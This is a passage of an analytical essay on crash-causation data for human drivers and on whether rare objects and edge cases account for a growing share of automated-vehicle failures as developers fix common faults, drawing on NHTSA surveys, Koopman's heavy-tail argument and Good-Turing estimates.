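The survey's recognition figure often appears as 41%, because NHTSA divided the recognition errors by only the crashes in which the critical reason was attributed to the driver. Dividing by all crashes gives 38%. The Indiana team could cite both a recognition error and a decision error in the same crash, while the national researchers usually had to choose one, so the drop from 56% in Indiana to 38% nationally doesn't show that drivers became more observant.

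Naturalistic driving studies record people's everyday driving in cars fitted with instruments. NHTSA completed one with 100 cars in 2006. Unlike the other studies, it captured near-crashes as well as crashes, and near-crashes could include a driver swerving around a box. But NHTSA notes that the study was not designed for the in-depth, on-scene investigations needed to identify what led to a crash.

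### What a recognition error is

In the 1,183-case analysis, a recognition error could be inattention, looking without seeing, or an obstructed view. An inattentive driver might be daydreaming as traffic stops ahead. A driver who looks without seeing might check an intersection and then pull out in front of a motorcycle, and one with an obstructed view might pull out from behind a hedge.

The national survey has its own subdivisions:

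| Recognition error | Share of all recognition errors |
|---|---|
| Inadequate surveillance (did not look, or looked but did not see) | 50% |
| Distraction inside the vehicle | 26% |
| Distraction outside the vehicle | 9% |
| Inattention, such as daydreaming | 8% |
| Other or unknown | 6% |

At least 44% of these errors were therefore lapses of attention. The "inadequate surveillance" category includes both drivers who never turned their heads and drivers who looked straight at the other vehicle. Only the second group resembles an ADS that fails to detect an object in view of its sensors, but the survey's published tables do not separate the two groups.

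The studies also classify obstructed views differently. The 1,183-case analysis counts them as recognition errors, while the other two studies count them as environmental factors. Obstructed views were a probable cause of 12.1% of the Indiana crashes but the critical reason for only 0.3% of those in the national survey. The gap is probably this large because a driver who pulls out past a hedge has usually also made an error, such as not looking carefully. Researchers who may list several causes can record both the hedge and the error, but those who must choose one will tend to choose the error.

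Many of the boundaries between error categories are conventions, as Treat and colleagues acknowledge. They always counted inattention as a recognition error, even if it seemed to come from a bad decision, and excessive speed as a decision error, even if the driver had misperceived the road. Their recognition category also includes failures to understand a situation, so it is broader than perception in an ADS.

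Most recognition errors involved ordinary things. The leading human error in Indiana was "improper lookout", a probable cause of 23.1% of crashes. In most of those crashes (16.4% of the total), a driver was entering a road from a side street or alley. Inattention was a probable cause of 15.0% of crashes. Drivers most often failed to pay attention to traffic stopping or slowing ahead (5.5%) or to signs and signals (4.3%).

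In the national survey, an object or animal was the critical event in an estimated 30,000 crashes, and a recognition error was the critical reason in 828,000. Even if drivers had failed to recognize the object or animal in all 30,000, those crashes would make up only 3.6% of the crashes caused by recognition errors. This rough upper limit does not cover rare forms of vehicle, such as a pickup being towed backwards, which the survey would presumably have counted as another vehicle.

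### Objects and animals in the road

Two of the studies counted objects and animals directly:

| Study | What it counted | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana, in-depth team | Object in the road, probable cause | 1 of 420 | 0.2% |
| Indiana, in-depth team | Animal in the road, probable cause | 3 of 420 | 0.7% |
| National survey | Object or animal, critical event | 72 of 5,471 | 1.4%, weighted |

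The Indiana figures add up to at most four crashes, or about 1%. With so few crashes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.4%, so the two studies are consistent. The 1,183-case analysis can't provide a third figure because it had no category for striking an object or an animal. Its nine categories included rear-end crashes, lane changes and several kinds of intersection crash.

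Even 1.4% is too high an estimate for rare objects in the human data, because the survey counts objects and animals together, and deer are common in much of the country. If animals outnumbered objects three to one, as they did in Indiana, objects alone would account for about 0.35% of crashes. The Indiana ratio comes from only four crashes, so this figure is just an illustration.

Other entries in the survey are easy to mistake for debris crashes. "Slick roads (ice, loose debris, etc.)" was the critical reason for 1.2% of crashes, but it refers to a slippery surface, not to a mattress or a ladder in the lane. The trees and poles that people hit don't belong in the count of objects either. When a driver takes a curve too fast and hits a tree, the critical event is leaving the road rather than hitting the tree. Leaving the road was the critical event in 22% of the crashes.

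The survey omits some collisions with real debris because it included a crash only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance was sent, and at least one light vehicle needed towing. A crash in which a car hits a deer and drives away with a broken headlight would not qualify, although the driver might well call the police.

These rules left out most crashes. The survey represents about 876,000 crashes a year, while Khan and colleagues give figures for 2011 to 2015 that imply about 5.6 million police-reported crashes a year involving light vehicles, more than six times as many. The years differ, and NHTSA advises against comparing its survey with other databases, so this only roughly indicates how selective the survey was. It does mean the 1.4% can't be taken as objects' and animals' share of all police-reported crashes.

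The Indiana sample is better for that purpose, since about 70% to 80% of its crashes caused only property damage, similar to police-reported crashes nationally. But it is old, small and limited to one county. For part of the study, the researchers covered only crashes between 11:30 a.m. and 10:30 p.m., so they would have missed animal collisions late at night and around dawn.

The national survey has a major advantage over the data on automated vehicles because it records the trigger and the failure separately. A driver who looks down at the radio and hits a ladder can appear under both "object or animal" and "internal distraction". Researchers using California's disengagement reports had to choose between the two. NHTSA's published tables don't combine critical events with critical reasons, but the agency planned to release the case file, including narratives and photographs. A researcher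 could use it to count the crashes in which a driver failed to recognize an object in the road and to find out what each object was.

### The 94% figure

The survey's best-known figure comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), a two-page fact sheet that attributes the critical reason to the driver in 94% of crashes, with a margin of 2.2 percentage points. Vehicles and the environment account for about 2% each, and the reason is unknown in the other 2%. The fact sheet's rounded counts give 93.5% for drivers.

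NHTSA warns that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor an "assignment of the fault", but many people ignore this. For example, Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Survey* (2019), a newspaper column, has the headline "Driver at fault in 94% of crashes", although the column explains that the critical reason is often just the last failure in a chain.

In one of NHTSA's examples, a woman driving a pickup in the rain accelerated to pass a minivan, lost control, hit a concrete barrier and bounced back into the minivan. Her rear tires had only 1/32 of an inch of tread left. The researchers recorded the worn tires and the wet road as associated factors, but the critical reason was that she drove too fast for the conditions. The crash therefore counts toward the 94% of crashes in which the critical reason was assigned to the driver, even though better tires might have prevented it.

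The 2% for vehicles is even less reliable. The researchers did not inspect the vehicles in detail and relied mainly on what they could see from outside, so they mostly found problems with parts such as tires and brakes. In Indiana, where an engineer inspected the vehicles and a crash could have several causes, vehicle faults were a probable cause of 12.6% of crashes and a certain cause of 4.5%. A survey that barely inspected vehicles can't support an argument against vehicle safety inspections, though a resident's testimony to the Maine legislature, attached to a copy of NHTSA's fact sheet, cites the 94% and the 2% for that purpose.

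An ADS can't daydream or fall asleep, but it still has to detect other vehicles, predict what they will do and choose a speed, so the 94% is also not an estimate of the share of crashes that automation would prevent. The table below regroups the survey's critical reasons by what an ADS would need to do to avoid the same crash. The grouping is an interpretation, and the shares are calculated from NHTSA's weighted counts.

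| Critical reason in the human crash | Share of all crashes | What avoiding it would require of an ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction, inattention, sleep or illness | 21.7% | Little beyond working normally, since it has no direct equivalent of these lapses |
| Inadequate surveillance | 18.9% | Detecting the other road user in time |
| Speeding, illegal or aggressive driving, or following too closely | 18.8% | Planning rules that forbid these choices |
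| Poor control, overcorrection or panic | 9.6% | Reliable control, including on slippery roads |
| Wrong assumption about another driver, or misjudged gap or speed | 7.2% | Accurate perception and prediction |
| Other or unspecified driver error | 17.0% | Unclear |
| Vehicle, environment or unknown reason | 6.7% | Varies |

Only the crashes in the first row, about a fifth of the total, involve lapses that an ADS would avoid almost automatically, and it would still have to handle the scene that the distracted driver missed. Whether an ADS would avoid the crashes in the third row depends on what its developer allows. A company could program its cars never to speed, or it could let them keep up with faster traffic and retain some of the human risk.

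An ADS could also prevent crashes caused by another driver's error. For example, if a human driver ran a red light, an ADS in the other car might brake in time. But Khan and colleagues expect automated systems to make some of the same kinds of errors as human drivers, along with new ones, such as Pony.ai's rounding error. The human data includes no crashes caused by these new errors, so a preventability estimate based on it measures only the possible benefits.

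### Which comparisons with automated vehicles are sound

The 41% for human recognition errors is not directly comparable to the 17% of California's disengagement reports that Khan and colleagues assigned to perception, so the gap does not show that automated vehicles perceive the road much better than people do. The first figure is a share of serious crashes, while the second is a share of takeovers during testing, most of which ended without a crash. The two figures also rely on different definitions of error.

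Another case from NHTSA's survey shows how a crash's classification as a perception or decision error can depend on the coding. A driver turned left at night across the path of an oncoming car. Headlight glare had obscured her view of it, and she thought she had enough time. The researchers coded this as a misjudged gap or speed, which is a decision error. If an ADS misjudged an oncoming car's speed because glare had blinded its cameras, an engineer would probably call it a perception failure.

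In a third case, a woman drove past a stop sign completely covered by leaves and branches and hit an SUV. The crash counts as environmental because its critical reason was the covered sign. If an ADS drove past the same sign, the failure could be one of perception or mapping, depending on whether its developer expected it to get the sign's location from its map.

Prediction errors are even harder to compare, because none of the studies of human crashes has a separate category for them. The closest category in the national survey is a false assumption about what another road user would do, which was the critical reason in 4.5% of the crashes attributed to drivers. Drivers presumably make wrong predictions much more often than that, but researchers can seldom distinguish them from failing to look or taking a risk.

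The standard for what counts as an error differs too. Treat and colleagues compared each driver with an alert, sober person who drives defensively, and each vehicle with others built at the time. They point out that if they had expected every car to have radar-controlled brakes, they would have found many more vehicle faults. Automated vehicles have no such agreed standard, so whether an ADS detected a chain "late" depends on how early someone thinks it should have detected it.

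Comparing what triggered human and automated crashes is more reliable than comparing errors, because an object in the lane is the same whoever is driving. But the crashes have to be equally severe. In NHTSA's crash data, vehicles without a safety driver hit debris, chains, cables, ropes or animals in 41 of 1,033 crashes (4%), almost three times the 1.4% in the survey of human crashes. However, the survey included only crashes that involved a towed vehicle and an ambulance, while companies had to report much lighter contacts. A fair comparison would keep only the driverless crashes that meet the survey's criteria, and there may be too few of those to give a useful answer.

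The 1.2% that Teoh and colleagues found for fixed objects is close to the human 1.4% only by coincidence. They classified crashes by what the vehicle struck and excluded contacts with small debris, whereas the human figure is based on what made the crash imminent and includes animals.

Crash types are the most reliable basis for comparison, as long as the human and ADS data use the same definitions, locations and minimum severity. But they can't show whether a driver or an ADS failed to recognize something. Researchers need evidence about the seconds before the crash to determine that, and for human drivers much of it comes from memory. Treat and colleagues warn that drivers fill gaps in their memory with details that fit their view of themselves, and that an interviewer's wording can influence their answers. They cite an experiment in which people who watched a film of a staged collision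 were more likely to report broken glass, which the film did not show, when asked about the cars having "smashed into" each other instead of "hit" each other.

Investigators also know that a crash happened, which can make it seem more predictable than it was. Treat and colleagues therefore caution that removing a cause found in a certain percentage of crashes would not necessarily prevent that percentage of crashes. The same caution applies to an engineer who reviews an ADS crash and concludes that better recognition would have prevented it. The engineer can at least replay the sensor data through corrected software, which is not possible with a human driver.

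## Why the share should change as common faults are fixed

Human drivers made much the same kinds of errors in the 1970s as in the 2000s, but an ADS changes whenever its developer fixes a fault. If developers fix common faults first, rare causes should account for a growing share of the remaining failures without becoming more frequent. Much of the theory behind this expectation comes from Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years.

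### Koopman's heavy tail

A distribution has a heavy tail if it contains so many rare events that their combined probability is substantial. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two hypothetical vehicles that each meet an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles. Over a billion test miles, each meets about 1,000 surprises. The vehicles differ only in how many kinds of surprise they can meet.

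| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during testing | Probably all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Very long, if the fixes work | 1.01 million miles |

The two vehicles have the same failure rate when testing starts, but fixing each surprise as it appears makes only one of them much safer. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, concluded that removing even many defects from an almost endless pool hardly improves safety. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards might cost too much, even if a vehicle handles every known hazard well.

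Nobody has shown that real failures follow this pattern. Koopman's slide on the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and the abstract in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that such a distribution "could" defeat a process of driving, failing and fixing. A heavy tail of driving conditions would not prove that failures have one too. As *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out, a rare case isn't necessarily difficult, even if it never came up during development. For example, a car may stop for a sofa on the road even if it was never trained or tested on one.

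Rare conditions would have to be far more dangerous than ordinary ones to cause most failures. When Waymo searched its driving data for difficult, unusual scenes, only 0.03% of the data qualified after human review, according to *WOD-E2E* (2025). If that figure is typical of Waymo's driving, the failure rate in those scenes would need to be about 370 times the ordinary rate for them to account for 10% of failures, and about 3,300 times for them to account for half.

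### How repairs change the share

Suppose common faults cause 9 failures per million miles and rare ones cause 1. The table shows how the rare faults' share of failures changes as the developer fixes only the common ones.

| Common faults removed | Common failures per million miles | Rare failures per million miles | Rare share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 4.5 | 1 | 18% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1 | 53% |
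| 99% | 0.09 | 1 | 92% |

When rare failures make up 53% of the total, the car has 81% fewer failures than it started with. A high share can therefore be a sign of progress. The share rises only if rare failures fall by a smaller proportion than common ones. If the developer also removed 90% of the rare failures, the share would stay at 10%.

The number of rare failures can also rise because a fleet drives more. Entrepreneur's *Waymo has nearly 4000 cars on the road* describes "edge cases", such as cars driving over exploding fireworks, as increasingly common while Waymo's fleet has quintupled. At the same rates per mile, five times as much driving would produce about five times as many rare and ordinary failures alike, so the rare share would stay about the same.

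Rare objects are also only one kind of rare cause. *Dash2Sim* (2026) lists them alongside rare road layouts, behavior and environmental conditions. If objects caused a quarter of the rare failures in the table, their share of all failures would rise from 2.5% to only 13% after the developer removed 90% of the common faults.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman defines an edge case more broadly still, as anything the training data under-represents. This can be a new combination of familiar things. For example, a car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it around. It can even be a common object that was missing from the training data. Koopman's team found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had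 not included rain or construction zones.

Koopman argues that unless equipment is defective, any mistake by an automated vehicle is by definition an edge case. This definition helps engineers decide what data to collect, but it makes it impossible to test the prediction that the share of failures with rare causes will rise as common faults are fixed. Under this definition, nearly all failures would have rare causes from the beginning, so no repair could raise the share much. A test needs a definition of "rare" that does not depend on whether the car failed.

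### Estimating the chance of a new type of failure

A developer can't count the types of failure that it has not seen, but it can estimate how often they will occur. The method, named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, came out of wartime work on the Enigma codes. The Good-Turing estimate is:

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) ÷ (all failures seen)

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives a short justification. If you remove one failure from the record and no other failure of its type remains, the removed failure would have looked new. Repeating this for every failure gives the proportion that would have looked new, which equals the number of types seen once divided by the total number of failures.

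The estimate would be very different for Koopman's two vehicles. Over a billion miles, the vehicle with 100 kinds of surprise would meet almost none of them exactly once, so its estimate would be close to zero. For the vehicle with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises over the same distance would be the only one of their kind, so its estimate would be 99%.

The hypothetical record below contains 20 failures over two million miles.

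| Broad type | Failures | Narrower types |
|---|---|---|
| Car enters a closed lane | 6 | 3 marked by cones, 2 by a patrol car, 1 by a ramp sign |
| Car wrongly predicts another vehicle's path | 5 | 3 cars, 1 truck, 1 motorcycle |
| Car hits a barrier across its path | 4 | 2 chains, 1 gate arm, 1 cable |
| Car hits debris | 4 | 1 ladder, 1 mattress, 1 box, 1 strip of tire |
| Car stalls in smoke | 1 | 1 stall in smoke |

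Only one of the five broad types occurs once, so the estimate is 1 in 20, or 5%. Ten of the 14 narrower types occur once, which raises the estimate to 10 in 20, or 50%. Separating the failures by street and weather as well might make all 20 unique and raise it to 100%, while using only three types (road users, objects and scenes) would reduce it to zero.

The estimate also predicts the failure rate that would remain if the developer repaired every type already seen. The cars in the example fail 10 times per million miles. Repairing the types would reduce that to about 0.5 if they are defined broadly, or about 5 if they are defined narrowly. Which prediction is right depends on whether a repair for chains also works for cables. A type is therefore best defined as a group of failures that one repair would prevent, although a developer may not know which failures belong to the group until it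 has tried the repair.

Recalls come close to this definition. Three of the 58 events described in Waymo's eight recalls were the only event in their recall, so the estimate is about 5%. The true figure is probably higher, because a fault that has occurred only once is less likely to lead to a recall.

A new type of failure need not involve a rare object. In the example, a wrong prediction about a bus would be new under the narrower definition. But the same reasoning can be applied to barriers and debris alone. Six of the ten types that occurred once involve them, so the chance that the next failure involves a new kind of barrier or debris is about 6 in 20, or 30%. With so few failures, these estimates could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points.

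Research on wearable motion sensors shows the same sensitivity to definitions. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the Good-Turing idea to situations with too few training examples, as well as those with none. It divides 1,533 sensor recordings into 14 types by activity, then into 44 by adding the sensor's tilt, and into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. Each finer division put more of the data into types with too few examples.

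In a separate set of 1,674 recordings from wearable devices, divided even more finely, about 95% of the data belonged to types with fewer than five examples. About 95% of a set of 275 hospital admissions also belonged to types that rare. Pal and colleagues see this match as evidence of a general property of machine learning, but the evidence is weak because they chose how finely to divide both datasets. Regardless of that choice, 275 admissions spread over detailed diagnosis codes would leave few examples of most codes.

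Using only a few broad categories can make a dataset look complete. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) notes that a database with only two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, could cover both immediately. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) studied how the number of categories affects the amount of data needed to see them all in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They used the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many random draws it takes to collect a full set. If all categories are equally common, seeing all of them takes about 520 draws on average for 100 categories and about 7,500 for 1,000, but it takes much longer if some are rare.

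Good-Turing estimates also assume that failures are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, and a fleet violates both assumptions. Koopman, Kane and Black give Halloween costumes, floods and clock changes as examples of events that can affect many cars at once. Counting a hundred stalls in one blackout as separate failures would lower the estimated chance that the next failure is new, although the stalls amount to one event. Each software update changes the distribution, so a developer should calculate the estimate separately for each version.

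The method can still work when the distribution has a heavy tail. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites a proof that, for a class of heavy-tailed distributions, the estimate's percentage error shrinks toward zero as data accumulates. The error may not shrink this way for some other distributions.

### Why the share might not rise

The repair calculation assumes the cars keep driving on the same kinds of road. But companies expand into new cities and onto freeways, where faults they had nearly eliminated elsewhere can return. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo car that stopped on a freeway just after an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. In Miami, a passenger reported that construction had brought a Waymo car to the edge of its service area, where it braked abruptly and blocked a freeway ramp. Neither case seems to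 involve a strange object.

Expanding to new types of road can reverse the trend. Suppose the fleet with 0.9 common and 1 rare failure per million miles moves half its driving to freeways, where common faults cause 5 failures per million miles and the rare rate is unchanged. The average common rate rises to 2.95 per million miles, and the rare share falls from 53% to 25%.

Expansion can also bring new rare objects, so it isn't certain whether the share will rise or fall. Koopman expects edge cases to cause increasing problems as robotaxi services grow. Koopman, Kane and Black note that a different location or season can change which edge cases a developer has left unresolved.

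Repairs can also fail or cause new faults. For example, a new prediction method contributed to Waymo's school bus violations. The violations continued after the remedy, and so did entries into closed freeway lanes. Koopman suspects that end-to-end machine learning makes some bad behavior hard to remove by retraining, though he calls this speculation.

These repeated failures don't fit the heavy-tail picture well, because the same kind of failure would seldom return if each came from a different member of a huge pool. *Dash2Sim* lists failures in work zones from several companies between 2022 and 2026. A developer that keeps having trouble with work zones has a known problem to solve, even if each failure could be described as a new combination of cones, signs and lanes. A federal regulator made a similar point about emergency scenes in a July 2026 letter quoted by Entrepreneur, writing that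 they "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

A general repair could reduce rare failures much faster than fixing them one at a time, because a car can avoid an object without identifying it as a ladder or a bed frame. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes treating any low-confidence detection as a potentially unknown object and using it to trigger further reasoning. If a method like this prevented 80% of the rare failures in the repaired fleet, their rate would fall from 1 to 0.2 per million miles and their share from 53% to 18%.

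The method can't catch a chain that the detector misses completely, because there is no low-confidence detection to flag. It would also miss confident mistakes, and Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident about edge cases. Flagging more detections as unknown would catch more strange objects but produce more false alarms. The method also wouldn't help a car that recognizes every cone but doesn't understand that the lane is closed.

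Remote assistance is another general remedy, and Koopman considers it essential to current robotaxis. It works only if the car detects that it needs help, the assistant understands the scene and doesn't make a dangerous mistake, and there is enough time and control to resolve the problem. It could also turn some collisions caused by rare objects into stalls, which would lower the share of crashes caused by rare objects and raise their share of stalls.

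### Data that would test the argument

A proper test would follow one fleet through several software versions on the same roads. The developer would record the miles driven and every failure, including what triggered it and which stage of the ADS went wrong. It would also need to define failure types and decide what counts as rare before looking at the results. If the argument is right, common failures per mile should fall faster than rare ones, and a growing proportion of failures should be of new types. If general repairs work well, rare failures should fall just as quickly as common ones.

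*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a post on Koopman's blog, proposes tracking how often surprises occur. Engineers would investigate each incident and count it only if it revealed something missing from the system's requirements or training, not if the developer had built a known function badly. They would have to include near misses, since a harmless encounter can reveal the same gap as a crash. This count is more informative than a count of disengagements, but it could rise either because the software had become worse or because the roads had changed.

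Methods that track only the total failure rate can't show whether this share changes. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that software reliability growth models, which project how quickly failures will decline, can't be trusted in advance. The models' results can depend heavily on an assumed rate of improvement. In an example from *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025), lowering that parameter from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the miles needed to reach a safety target from 4 trillion to about 10²¹.

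No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether rare causes account for a larger share of ADS failures as developers fix common faults. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found that a power law described both ordinary driving and rare, dangerous deviations better than models based on the normal distribution. This is evidence that vehicle behavior has heavy tails, but a single fault could produce many of the deviations.

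*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) includes dated disengagements from Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox between December 2017 and November 2019. A researcher could use them to study how often each company's cars disengaged over time, but would still have to classify the causes and would learn nothing about current software. The federal crash data is newer. In that data, the share of driverless crashes that were forward impacts fell slightly between 2023 and early 2025, but those impacts include collisions with ordinary objects, and the drop could be due to chance.
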